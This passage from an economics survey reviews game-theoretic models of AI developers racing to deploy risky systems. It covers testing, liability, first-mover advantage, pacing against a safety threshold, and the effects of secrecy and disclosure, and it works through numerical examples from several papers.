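δ[(1 − p) − p(1 − β)L]

Deploying at once is better than testing first if p is below 1/{1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L}. Testing first is better than never deploying if p is below 1/[1 + (1 − β)L].

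Suppose L = 4, δ = 1 and β = 0.75. The firm deploys immediately when p is below 0.25, tests first when p is between 0.25 and 0.50, and never deploys when p is above 0.50. At p = 0.30, deploying immediately is worth 0.20 and testing first is worth 0.40. A clean test lowers p from 0.30 to 0.097, which is low enough to deploy because a single period of deployment is worthwhile whenever p is below 1/(1 + L), or 0.20.

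A better test makes the firm more patient, but also more willing to attempt dangerous projects. If the test caught 90 per cent of unsafe systems, the firm would deploy at once only below p = 0.22, but it would be willing to test and perhaps deploy a system with p as high as 0.71. Choi and colleagues show that a test has no effect if β is below δ/(1 + δ), which is one half here. The firm then either deploys at once or never does. Testing first is not worthwhile in that case, because deployment reveals for certain whether the system is safe and earns a period's income if it is.

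### Adding a rival

If two firms deploy in the same period, they share the market equally, and a firm with an unsafe system incurs only half of L because it has half the customers. If one firm deploys first and its system proves safe, that firm keeps a share k of the market when its rival deploys in the second period. A first-mover advantage means k is more than one half. Each firm can see whether its rival's deployed system is safe, but not the rival's test results.

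With a correlation ρ of 0.5 between the two systems' risks, as in the earlier example, a rival's success lowers the firm's estimate of the probability that its own system is unsafe from 0.30 to 0.15, and a rival's failure raises it to 0.65. If the firm's system passes its own test, these probabilities fall to 0.04 and 0.32. Since 0.32 is above the 0.20 cutoff for deploying, the firm will abandon a system that has passed its test if the rival's fails, even though its own has a 68 per cent chance of being safe. If ρ were below 0.29, the firm would deploy after passing the test despite the rival's failure.

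The incentives are clearest at ρ = 1, where the rival's experience settles the question for both firms. The table gives each firm's expected payoff when L = 4, δ = 1 and k = 0.75.

| p | Unsafe systems the test catches | Both deploy at once | Firm deploys alone | Firm waits while rival deploys | Both wait and test | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.16 | Both deploy |
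| 0.28 | 75% | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.12 | One deploys |
| 0.30 | 75% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.09 | Neither deploys |
| 0.25 | 90% | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.28 | Both deploy |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.38 | Both or neither |

A developer lets its rival deploy first only when p is between 0.27 and 0.29. At p = 0.28, for example, the developer that waits expects a payoff of 0.18 and the one that deploys expects 0.14, so each would rather be the one that waits. But if neither deployed, each would expect only 0.12, so one of them deploys. With a weaker first-mover advantage (k = 0.55), the range would be 0.22 to 0.25.

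At p = 0.30, neither firm would deploy first. Both would gain from deploying together, but if one deployed, the other would gain even more by waiting and watching. Choi and colleagues call this free-rider outcome insufficient entry.

When the test catches 90 per cent of unsafe systems, the firms make the opposite mistake. At p = 0.25 both would be better off if they both waited and tested, but each gains by deploying, regardless of what the other does. The result is a race to the bottom in which both deploy immediately. The improved test raises the value of waiting together from 0.16 to 0.28, but neither firm changes its behaviour, because a firm that expects its rival to wait can still get 0.31 by deploying first.

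### Fear of missing out

With a perfect test, a firm that expects its rival to wait no longer gains by deploying first, because it gets 0.31 by deploying and 0.38 by waiting. But if it expects its rival to deploy, it gets 0.25 by deploying too and 0.19 by waiting. Each firm therefore does best to copy the other, and both may deploy just because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

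A rival's deployment halves a firm's expected loss from joining in. At p = 0.25, a firm that deploys alone for one period loses 0.25 on average, while two firms that deploy together lose 0.125 each. Deploying early also protects a firm's place in the later market, which is worth 0.19 here, so deploying is worthwhile only if the rival deploys too.

This depends heavily on the assumption that an unsafe system with half the customers costs its developer half as much. If each firm were liable for the full 4 regardless of its market share, deploying alongside a rival at p = 0.25 would yield −0.25, and a firm would do better to wait. Halving the liability is reasonable for harm that grows with use, such as bad medical advice, but much less so for a catastrophe that a single copy of the system could cause.

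### How the problem changes as the danger rises

When correlation is imperfect, Choi and colleagues work out the full pattern only for L = δ = 1. In that case, deploying for a single period loses money on average if p is above one half. If p is below one half, both firms deploy at once, which is also best for them jointly. Above one half, the outcome depends on which of three ranges p falls in. With k = 0.8, for example, firms may deploy too early when p is between 0.50 and 0.62 and too little when it is between 0.62 and 0.73. Above 0.73 there is no distortion, because the firms would hold back even if they acted together.

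In the lowest range of p, there is a good chance that both systems are safe and that the firms will share a market, so an early lead is valuable. As p rises, a lead is less likely to pay off, and a firm avoids a larger expected loss by letting its rival take the risk. A stronger first-mover advantage widens the range in which firms race and narrows the range in which they deploy too little.

These ranges show which mistake is possible at each belief, but whether it happens also depends on β and ρ. Suppose p = 0.60, k = 0.8 and ρ = 1. Racing is the only equilibrium if the test catches between 82 and 86 per cent of unsafe systems. If the test is better than that, both racing and waiting are equilibria. To draw the boundaries, Choi and colleagues assume that firms will then wait, which both prefer. If firms cannot count on each other to wait, races are possible under many more conditions, including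 at some beliefs in the range where the usual mistake is to deploy too little.

Insufficient deployment occurs in a narrower range of cases. At p = 0.65, again with k = 0.8 and ρ = 1, it occurs only if the test catches between 68 and 73 per cent of unsafe systems. The solution does not cover weaker tests. The model therefore shows that free-riding can stop AI firms from deploying, but gives little reason to expect this to happen often.

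A higher liability moves the whole pattern to lower values of p. With L = 4, k = 0.75 and ρ = 1, a race is possible when p is between 0.20 and 0.27, and insufficient deployment is possible when p is between 0.27 and 0.33. The pattern can therefore be relevant even if a developer would not consider releasing a system it thought was more likely to be dangerous than safe (p above 0.50).

### Why correlation encourages both racing and waiting

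An early lead is most valuable if both systems turn out to be safe. If the leader's system is unsafe, the leader has to withdraw it, and if the rival's is unsafe, a good test will keep the rival out of the market anyway. The chance that both are safe is

(1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p)

At p = 0.25 this rises from 0.56 when the risks are unrelated to 0.75 when they are identical. With a perfect test and k = 0.7, the expected gain from leading therefore rises from 0.11 to 0.15. A race becomes possible when the gain exceeds 0.125, the loss that each firm bears when both deploy, so in this case correlation makes a race possible.

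Correlation also makes a rival's experience more informative, which is a reason to wait. Which effect matters more depends on the test. If a firm would trust a clean test even after the rival's system had failed, it learns nothing useful by waiting, and the rival's deployment makes it more eager to deploy. If the rival's failure would change its decision, waiting has some value. A more homogeneous industry is therefore more prone to racing in the lower range of p and mostly more prone to waiting in the middle range.

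Firms can have a reason to wait even when ρ is zero. If p is above one half, a rival that deploys first will probably have to withdraw its system, leaving the market to the other firm. Choi and colleagues describe this as free-riding on the rival's exit. This free-riding requires a weak first-mover advantage and customers who blame only the firm responsible, but an AI catastrophe might well turn customers against its competitors too.

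### What liability can correct

Society has more at stake than the firm. If the system is safe, consumers receive a benefit C on top of the firm's profit of 1, and if it is unsafe, the total harm is D. To find the best policy for society, we replace 1 with 1 + C and L with D in the one-firm formulas. The firm's thresholds then match society's if

L = D/(1 + C)

With C = 2 and D = 12, the right liability is 4. The firm should pay less than the full harm because it receives only part of the benefit. If it had to pay the full 12, it would deploy at once only when p was below 0.10, although deploying at once is best for society up to 0.25.

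The rule becomes hard to apply when the harm is very large. If D were 1,200, the firm should be liable for 400, which might be more than it owns. If it could pay only 4, it would deploy immediately whenever p was below 0.25, while society's limit would be about 0.003. Choi and colleagues also discuss work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who find that a tax on AI developers cannot achieve the best outcome when regulators do not know what the developers believe about the danger.

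With two firms, the rule aligns their joint interest with society's, but each firm can still act against that joint interest. If C = 2 and D = 12, the correct liability in the table is 4, yet the firms still race at p = 0.25 when the test catches 90 per cent of unsafe systems. A liability above 4.5 would stop that race, but it would make a firm without a rival too cautious.

Free-riding may do no harm to the public. At p = 0.30, with a test that catches 75 per cent of unsafe systems, the firms hold back even though deploying would be better for them and, if D = 12, for society too. If D were 24 and the liability remained at 4, society would benefit from their holding back. Choi and colleagues concentrate their policy advice on races because waiting is best for society when a catastrophe would be very damaging and both periods matter about equally. The remaining problem is then to stop firms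 from deploying early.

Choi and colleagues propose reducing both the first-mover advantage and the correlation. Support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would give customers an alternative to the leading firm's product. More computing power and data for academic researchers would encourage a wider variety of methods. These proposals may conflict, because systems would become more alike if many firms built on the same open model. If such measures are not enough, Choi and colleagues see a case for direct regulation based on risk assessment, as in the EU's AI Act.

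### If deployment reveals the danger slowly

In the model, a firm that lets its rival deploy first always learns by the next period whether the rival's system is safe, because an unsafe system causes a catastrophe in the period it is deployed. Suppose instead that a period lasts one year and a dangerous system breaks down at a rate of 0.5 a year. Even at ρ = 1, a year without a breakdown at the rival would then lower p only from 0.30 to 0.21, whereas a clean result from the firm's own test would lower it to 0.097.

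Slow learning gives a firm less reason to watch its rival but does not reduce the advantage of going first, so it would presumably lead to more racing and less free-riding than the model predicts.

The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further damage. A company can do this with a service that runs on its own computers, but not with an AI model whose weights others have downloaded. If the damage continued into the second period, the lone firm in the example would deploy at once only if p were below 0.125, half the previous limit. Open-weight release may therefore both weaken the first-mover advantage and remove the ability to withdraw an unsafe system, on which the case for early deployment depends.

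In the model, a firm also cannot begin with a small release, although the model implies that this would be very attractive. A firm with half the market causes half the harm but still learns for certain whether its system is safe. By the same logic, a lone firm at p = 0.30 could release to a tenth of its customers and learn just as much. That would be worth 0.65, compared with 0.40 for testing and 0.20 for full deployment. In practice, some dangers would not show up among so few users. Qi assumes that a wider release reveals more and does proportionately more harm, and argues that a firm should release narrowly first and expand once it has seen the results. Qi also argues that competition pushes the firm to full release sooner when the first-mover advantage is stronger. The preprint gives only a sketch of a proof for this part of its argument.

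### Choosing a release date

In Qi's main model, firms' systems become better and safer the longer they work on them, but firms do not learn about danger. In the worked example, quality after t units of time is 1 − e^(−t), and firms discount the future at 10 per cent. A firm without a rival would release at t = 2.40, when quality is 0.91. If the first to release gets 70 per cent of the market, competition brings the first release forward to t = 0.38, when quality is 0.32.

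Qi states that both firms release at that point, and cites clusters of releases by AI companies as support for the model, but the payoffs in the preprint imply otherwise. If one firm releases at 0.38, the other gets 0.15 by releasing at the same moment and 0.21 by waiting until 2.40. The model therefore predicts one rushed release followed by a much better one. Because the leader also gets 0.21, a developer loses nothing by letting a rival go first.

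A charge equal to the social harm would delay the first release only to 0.78, while the best date for society is 2.64. Choi and colleagues also find that making firms pay for harm does not by itself stop them from racing. A minimum quality standard would work better in this model, because neither firm could release before meeting it.

Qi claims that a compulsory waiting period would make systems worse, because regulators would freeze each system during the review and firms would submit unfinished systems earlier to keep their place in the market. This does not follow from the payoffs either. A fixed delay reduces the value of every submission by the same proportion, whenever the firm makes it, so it gives firms no reason to submit earlier. They would release systems of the same quality, only later. A waiting period could still be useless if developers are not allowed to improve their systems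 during it and the reviewers find nothing.

### When a laggard gambles

A firm in Choi and colleagues' model can safely watch its rival deploy, because a catastrophe harms only the deployer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft from 2022, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe instead assume that a disaster harms both sides and ends the game. Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Their knowledge of a technology advances at random through three levels, and at the highest level it is safe and certain to work. Before then, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or, at the middle level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by somewhat less, and the size of this loss measures the enmity between them.

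In a simplified calculation, whether a state that is behind takes the risk of deploying depends on how bad losing the race would be. Suppose that its rival will win unless it deploys now, and that deploying leads to disaster with probability 0.11, to victory with probability 0.29, and otherwise to the rival winning anyway. If disaster counts as a loss of 1 and losing the race as 0.6, the expected loss is 0.60 from waiting and 0.47 from deploying, so the state deploys. If losing the race counts as only 0.2, the expected loss is 0.20 from waiting and 0.23 from deploying, so it lets the rival win. In the full model too, under certain conditions, the state that is behind deploys if enmity and the chance that its attempt will end the race are both high enough. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia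 might.

A close race can therefore be safer than an unequal one. A desperate laggard that catches up can deploy an AI that is just as capable as before but better understood. In one of the paper's illustrations, this lowers the risk of disaster from 0.11 to 0.01 per attempt. When enmity is lower or the laggard is less capable, catching up raises the risk, because the laggard would otherwise have stayed out of the race.

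Safer technology can also increase the overall danger, because states may deploy versions they would otherwise have avoided. In an example with enmity of 0.3, one state is ahead and the most capable version has a 21 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. Both states can then hold back at first, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy a weaker and safer version. If research lowers the risk to 16 per cent, both deploy the most capable version at every stage, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. Further improvements do reduce the danger, since the states are already using the riskiest version available.

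A laggard that holds back does so because it would rather lose than risk a disaster. It is not free-riding, because neither state learns from the other's attempts. A leader that expects a desperate laggard to deploy has a reason to take more risk itself, so that it can win before the laggard causes a disaster that would harm them both.

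## Can rivals slow down together when a shared disaster threatens?

The states in Stafford and colleagues' model either deploy or wait. AI developers can also slow down, watch whether the rival does the same, and speed up again if it does not. Fudenberg and Koh study this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. The players in their model have nothing to learn about the danger, so the belief p plays no part. As in the experimentation games, each player chooses an intensity between 0 and 1 at every moment.

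### Two firms and a safety threshold

A firm can develop at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g, where g is between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate depends only on how far the leading firm is above the threshold. Two firms at the threshold can avoid all danger by pacing, which means developing at speed g.

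If a firm's own capability is A and its rival's is B, its profit at any moment is

e^(αA − βB)

so its own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. (In Choi and colleagues' model, β was the accuracy of a test.) α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Development itself costs nothing.

Fudenberg and Koh use an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of r = 3. If firms discount at 30 per cent a year, one unit of time is ten years. Profits then grow by 10 per cent a year when both firms race and by 5 per cent when both pace.

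### How much danger makes pacing possible

Suppose both firms start at the threshold. If they pace forever, no disaster occurs, and each firm's payoff, as a multiple of its current profit, is

1/[r − g(α − β)] = 0.40

If they race and the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, the payoff is

1/[r − (α − β) + λ]

The hazard generally rises as the firms move further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the true, rising hazard. In their example, the hazard is 6.41 times the leading firm's distance above the threshold, which gives an effective hazard of 0.9 and a racing payoff of 1/2.9, or about 0.345.

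The main theorem compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which are 0.5 and 1 in the example.

| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Can the firms pace forever from the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

The cutoffs measure the growth a firm loses by slowing down. A firm that drops from full speed to g loses (1 − g)α = 1. If its rival slows down too, the firm regains (1 − g)β = 0.5, so each firm's net loss is only 0.5. Below an effective hazard of 0.5, the added safety doesn't make up for even this smaller loss. Either firm could then leave a pacing arrangement and secure at least the racing payoff, whatever its rival did. Between 0.5 and 1, slowing down benefits a firm if its rival also slows down but not if the rival keeps racing. Above 1, a firm in the lead gains by slowing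 down even if its rival keeps racing.

If one unit of time is ten years, the cutoffs are hazards of 5 and 10 per cent a year. At a constant 9 per cent a year, two racing firms can expect a disaster after about eleven years, yet racing is still an equilibrium. Pacing is also an equilibrium and would leave both firms better off, but the theorem does not determine which equilibrium will occur. Between the cutoffs, the public calls for pacing that prompted the paper could matter by changing what the firms expect of each other.

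### What the leader and the follower do

A firm that is behind races until it catches up. This increases the follower's profit without adding to the danger, because only the leader's capability affects the danger. The leader's choice is harder, because slowing down lets the follower catch up and leaves the leader dependent on what the follower does next.

In the paper's example, the leader is at the threshold with a lead of 0.10, the progress a firm makes in one year at full speed. If the leader paces, the follower catches up in two years, and there is no danger in the meantime. If the follower then keeps racing and the leader joins in, the slowdown is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start, so the safe interval doesn't make up for the lost lead. But if the follower will pace once it has caught up, the same slowdown is worth 0.370 by the paper's formulas,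 and the leader should slow down.

A long lead makes it harder for rivals to slow down together. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader at the threshold slows down only if its lead is less than 0.29, or about three years of progress at full speed. With a longer lead, it would have to pace alone for so long that it prefers to race forever. This contradicts the view that a developer is freer to be cautious when no rival is close behind. When the effective hazard is above 1, a leader at the threshold paces no matter how long its lead is.

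The firms may also wait too long to pause. If they are level but above the threshold, they can pause until safety catches up, but their existing systems remain dangerous during the pause. At a constant hazard of 0.9, they will pause for at most 0.12 units of time, or about fifteen months. If safety needs longer than that, pausing is in neither firm's interest and both race, even though each expects the other to pause whenever a pause is worthwhile. Firms that start at the threshold, where restraint would have been stable, reach this point after racing for the same fifteen months.

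When the hazard rises gradually, a leader above the threshold may race a little further to extend its lead before pausing to let safety and its rival catch up.

### Why faster safety progress and patience favour pacing

Faster safety progress encourages racing by making it less dangerous, but it also lets pacing firms advance faster, so they gain less by racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that the second effect is at least as strong as the first when the hazard rises at most in proportion to the distance above the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the effective hazard falls from 0.9 to 0.54, but the cutoff above which racing is not an equilibrium falls from 1 to 0.5. The hazard is then above the cutoff, so racing stops being an equilibrium.

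Even very fast safety progress may not be enough. As g approaches 1, racing firms rise above the threshold only slowly, so the danger from racing shrinks along with the gain. With the example's other numbers, racing remains an equilibrium for g arbitrarily close to 1 if the hazard is less than 4 times the distance above the threshold.

Patience helps because the worst dangers of a race come late. If the discount rate falls from 3 to 2, firms give more weight to the years in which they would be far above the threshold. The effective hazard then rises from 0.9 to 1.12, and racing is again no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, patience doesn't change either cutoff.

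### What the threat of a race can enforce

In the equilibria described so far, firms respond only to current capabilities and the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also study subgame perfect equilibria, in which firms may respond to anything that has happened, provided they would want to carry out their threats.

The simplest such threat is to race forever if the rival ever departs from pacing. Under this threat, speeding up at an effective hazard of 0.9 lowers a firm's payoff from 0.40 to 0.345, so the firm has no reason to do it. The threat is credible if the hazard never rises above (1 − g)α, because racing is then the best response to a racing rival. Below an effective hazard of 0.5, the threat does not deter speeding up, because the firms prefer a race to pacing.

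Memory therefore does not widen the range in which firms can pace. In the bandit models, memory let parties punish a free-rider in ways that Markov strategies could not. Here Markov strategies already include a punishment, because a firm that speeds up changes the capabilities its rival responds to. Fudenberg and Koh prove a similar result for a much wider class of profit functions. As long as the hazard stays below a ceiling, firms can pace permanently if and only if each firm always finds pacing at least as good as a race.

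Memory does allow other kinds of cooperation, but not all of them are safe. A firm's progress raises its own profit by more than it lowers its rival's, so a large gap between the firms can increase their combined profit. If r + λ is less than α, and the constant hazard λ is in the range where both racing and pacing are equilibria, two firms can do better than pacing by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits. This cooperation takes them above the threshold and exposes everyone to a disaster that pacing would have avoided.

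For the same reason, low risk does not always make a race inevitable. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing is the only outcome when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms also discount the future heavily enough. With α = 2 and β = 1, the discount rate and the effective hazard must add up to more than 5. The running example's discount rate of 3 is too low, so their proof does not rule out other outcomes there.

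They also derive an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date, which holds in every subgame perfect equilibrium if r is greater than α and g is greater than one half. If a firm pauses, its rival controls the danger, and the rival has reason to limit it because a disaster would end its own profits too. Each firm can therefore guarantee itself some minimum payoff by pausing, so outcomes too dangerous to provide that payoff cannot be equilibria.

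The ceiling can be too loose to exclude anything. This happens, for example, when g = 0.75 and the hazard is a constant 5, ten times the level at which racing stops being a Markov perfect equilibrium. By the paper's formulas, the guaranteed payoff is then no better than the payoff from racing.

### When rivals see progress late

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. In practice, a developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between development and deployment. A new capability earns profit, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only once the firm deploys it.

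A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can then race unnoticed for L units of time and build a lead of (1 − g)L. When its rival finds out, it races too, but the lead remains. For a constant hazard λ, the firm's payoff from breaking the arrangement is

(1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The first part is what the firm earns from capabilities it developed while its rival was still pacing, and the second is what it earns from those it developed after the rival began to race.

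With λ = 0.9, this payoff is 0.345 if there is no lag and approaches 0.417 as the lag grows. It equals the pacing payoff of 0.40 at a lag of about 0.61, so pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than that. The longest lag depends strongly on the hazard:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium | In years, with ten-year units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
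| 0.7 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6.1 |
| 1 or more | Any lag | Any lag |

With these numbers, a lag of a few months would undermine pacing only when the hazard is barely high enough for the firms to want pacing. This is weak reassurance, because the numbers are illustrative and the model requires profits in a joint race to grow more slowly than firms discount them. The critical lag would presumably be shorter in an industry where a few months' lead was worth more.

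Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an external evaluator working inside the company. The evaluator need not speed up deployment. If each firm learns at once that the other has begun to race, it can respond before a lead builds up, and breaking the arrangement is again worth only 0.345. But below a hazard of 0.5, no amount of transparency helps, because the firms would rather race.

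Joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, however high the hazard. This holds under a weaker definition of equilibrium, which requires only that no firm would want to change its whole plan at the start, not that each firm would carry out its plan in every situation that might arise.

### Why danger restrains this race but not Tan's

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, higher risk makes restraint easier because a leader that slows down makes a disaster less likely for both firms. Tan's rivals, by contrast, deploy however terrible the catastrophe would be. Tan assumes that waiting does not affect the likelihood of a catastrophe, so the expected harm falls equally on leader and follower and cancels out.

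Tan's argument does apply to one situation in their model, where the two firms are level and one is certain to keep racing. That firm then determines the danger, so the other would lose profit and gain no safety by slowing down. Its best response is to race, whether the hazard is 0.9 or 90. Joint racing is therefore still an equilibrium under the weaker definition.

But a firm's plan to race whatever happens is not credible when the danger is high. If its rival falls behind, the firm becomes the leader and controls the danger, and at an effective hazard above 1 it then gains by slowing down at the threshold. The rival can foresee this, so it has some reason to expect restraint in return if it holds back.

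*Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)*, which models two countries that choose between a race and a moratorium, also finds that the prospect of a severe catastrophe can restrain the front-runner. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing 0, and the front-runner has a 70 per cent chance of winning if both race. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe with probability 0.1, while a winner that paused causes none. If pausing alone reduces the front-runner's chance of winning to 59 per cent, the paper's payoffs imply that it should pause, even while its rival races, whenever a catastrophe is worth less than about −0.68 to it. The severity of a catastrophe affects this choice because pausing makes one less likely, since the front-runner may still win and do so safely.

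Tan's assumption fits the very end of a race, whereas Fudenberg and Koh describe the years before it, when firms advance gradually and can change course. In their model, no lead ever becomes a final victory. If some level of capability did give one firm a decisive advantage, two pacing firms would face Tan's problem as they approached that level, and if they expected to race at the end, they might not hold back earlier.

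The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model lose only their own future profits in a disaster. If they also cared about the harm to society, pacing would be easier to sustain.

### If a firm cannot start again

Pacing between the two cutoffs depends on each firm's ability to speed up again. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) removes that ability. Each firm develops at full speed until it stops for good. Only developing the technology creates danger, so the firms face no further risk once both have stopped, and they keep their profits.

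With the profit function used above and a hazard that rises with capability, two firms acting together would stop when the hazard reached α − β = 1. Acting separately, they continue until it reaches α = 2. At a hazard of 1.5, both would gain from a joint stop, but if one stopped, the other would continue. Because stopping is irrevocable, the firm that had stopped could not threaten to resume, so the race goes further than the firms would like.

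When the hazard is above 2, each firm wants to stop if it knows that its rival will follow. But a firm that stops first loses ground and remains exposed to disaster until its rival notices. If the hazard stays close to 2.5 and r = 3, stopping first is better than racing forever only if the rival notices within 0.25 units of time on average, or two and a half years. If detection is slower, racing forever is an equilibrium and a disaster is certain. Slow detection therefore harms a firm that stops, whereas in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* it protects a firm that secretly speeds up.

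Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, stopping at once and racing until disaster strikes are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can do harm, because a firm that will soon learn of its rival's stop may prefer to wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops early. Even faster detection removes the problem.

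### Other firms, safety research and an unknown threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* covers only two firms. In the companion model, Fudenberg and Koh argue that their limit on how far the race can go extends to any number of firms, provided each immediately sees when another stops. But a third firm willing to race alone could overtake two firms that had slowed down and expose them to the danger they had given up profits to avoid.

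In the example, safety also advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If safety researchers need access to the most capable models, pacing could slow their work. But at an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing remains better than racing for both firms as long as safety advances at more than a tenth of full speed. Firms can also make safety advance faster if they divide their own resources between speed and safety, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

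The hardest assumption to defend is that both firms know where the threshold is. Two developers that each try to keep to the speed of safety may disagree about what that speed is. The more cautious one could mistake its rival's honest optimism for a broken promise and start the race that the threat was supposed to prevent. A firm that wanted to race could also claim that safety research had advanced further than it had. *Racing to Ruin* allows for some uncertainty, since its hazard can represent a disaster that strikes when capability crosses an unknown line. But both firms still agree on how likely the line is to be at each level of capability.

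## What happens when developers can hide what they do or what they know?

In Keller and Rady's model, every developer sees how much its rivals use the technology and every breakdown they suffer, but an AI developer can hide both its use and its breakdowns. Economists have modelled hidden activity and hidden findings separately, and the two have different effects.

### One quiet year, two beliefs

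In *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*, Bonatti and Hörner (2016) keep Keller and Rady's conclusive breakdowns and private harm but assume that nobody sees who is using the technology. Everyone still learns of a breakdown when it happens. Tax evasion has this structure, since evading is private but getting caught is usually public.

Suppose p, the probability that the technology is dangerous, starts at 0.30, and a dangerous technology breaks down at a rate of 0.5 a year. Developer A uses it for a year while B holds back, and each thinks there is an even chance that the other is using it. If no breakdown occurs, A's belief that the technology is dangerous falls to 0.17 and B's only to 0.26. If they could see each other's actions, both beliefs would fall to 0.21.

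A knows that the technology ran for a year without a breakdown. To B, the absence of a breakdown could also mean that nobody was using the technology. B therefore also lowers its estimate of the chance that A was active, from 50 to 47 per cent. The two developers have seen the same public events but now disagree about the danger, and neither knows what the other believes.

### Why developers start at random dates

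In the earlier example with r = 1, s = 2, h = 8 and λ = 1, a lone developer uses the technology whenever p is below 0.40. Let p be 0.38, and let one unit of time again be ten years.

If A knew when B would start, it should either start now or let B go first, because it learns nothing until somebody starts. If B goes first, A should join two years later, when B's use without a breakdown will have lowered A's belief to 0.33. Waiting for B is better than starting now unless B will start more than about fourteen years from now.

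No pair of fixed dates fits these rules. If A starts today, B will start in two years, but then A would rather wait until year four, at an expected cost of 1.59 instead of 1.65. B would then prefer year six, and so on. Once one developer's date is more than fourteen years away, the other prefers to start today, and the cycle repeats.

When actions are visible, developers avoid this cycle by using the technology partially, but this does not work when actions are hidden. If a developer secretly uses the technology a little more than planned and has no breakdown, it becomes more optimistic and wants to use the technology even more. It also prefers to delay any given amount of experimentation, because a rival's breakdown may make that experimentation unnecessary. Each developer therefore goes from no use to full use in one step.

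Bonatti and Hörner prove that in the only symmetric equilibrium each developer chooses its starting date at random, and that with two developers there is no other equilibrium. In the example, their formulas give each developer a 9 per cent chance of starting at once, a 37 per cent chance of starting during the next eleven years, and a 54 per cent chance of starting at the end of that period. If there has been no breakdown by then, a developer that has waited believes p is 0.33, while one that started at once believes it is 0.14.

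### What hidden activity costs

At p = 0.38, a lone developer's expected cost is 1.90. If the developer has a rival and their actions are visible to each other, it falls to 1.55 in the symmetric equilibrium, close to the 1.52 that a cooperating pair could achieve. If their actions are hidden, it falls only to 1.80, so secrecy removes about 70 per cent of the benefit of having a rival.

The encouragement effect disappears, because a rival can't be encouraged by trials it doesn't know about. Nobody starts when p is above 0.40, whereas developers who can see each other's trials experiment a little up to 0.456. Adding developers doesn't reduce the expected cost, which is still 1.80 for each of them when there are ten. The chance that any one of them starts at once falls to 1 per cent, and the latest starting date moves from year eleven to year seventeen.

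Secrecy has the opposite effect when developers are looking for good news, such as a breakthrough. Visible effort that produces nothing discourages rivals, so each developer holds back to avoid discouraging the others. Bonatti and Hörner show that when effort is hidden, developers work fully until q falls to the lone developer's cutoff. In the earlier example with q = 0.25, each of two rivals then has an expected payoff of 1.075, compared with 1.034 when effort is visible. They reached the same conclusion in their 2011 paper on good news for players who also share the benefits of a success. Secrecy about research effort may therefore speed up the search for new methods, even though secrecy about the use of a risky system slows learning about its dangers.

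These comparisons assume that a breakdown harms only the developer responsible. In the terminal example, visibility is useful because it discourages use. At p = 0.55, each developer holds back only because it expects its rival to join in if it starts. A developer that could start in secret would do so, which makes mutual restraint unstable at beliefs between 0.50 and 0.58, where it was stable when each developer could see what the other did.

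Bonatti and Hörner consider two remedies for private harm, neither of which requires developers to reveal their activity. An intermediary, such as a trade association, could privately advise each developer when to start, which would reduce the inefficient spread of start dates. Developers could also insure one another, so that the others partly compensate whoever suffers a breakdown. They report that a well-designed insurance scheme restores the cooperative outcome whether or not actions are visible.

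### Failures that rivals never hear about

A developer may also get a bad result from its own tests and drop a project without telling anyone. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) studies firms racing to be first to invest in a project of unknown quality. Each firm runs its own tests. If the project is bad, a test eventually fails, and rivals hear of the failure with some probability. Only the first firm to invest earns anything, and only if the project is good.

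In the example used to plot the equilibrium, the project is equally likely to be good or bad, it costs 0.7, and a success brings in 1, so investing breaks even once the probability that the project is bad has fallen to 0.30. If the unit of time is a year, tests of a bad project fail at a rate of 0.8 a year. If two firms disclose every failure, they learn from both sets of tests and invest after about six months without a failure. If they disclose none, each learns only from its own tests, and neither invests before about thirteen months.

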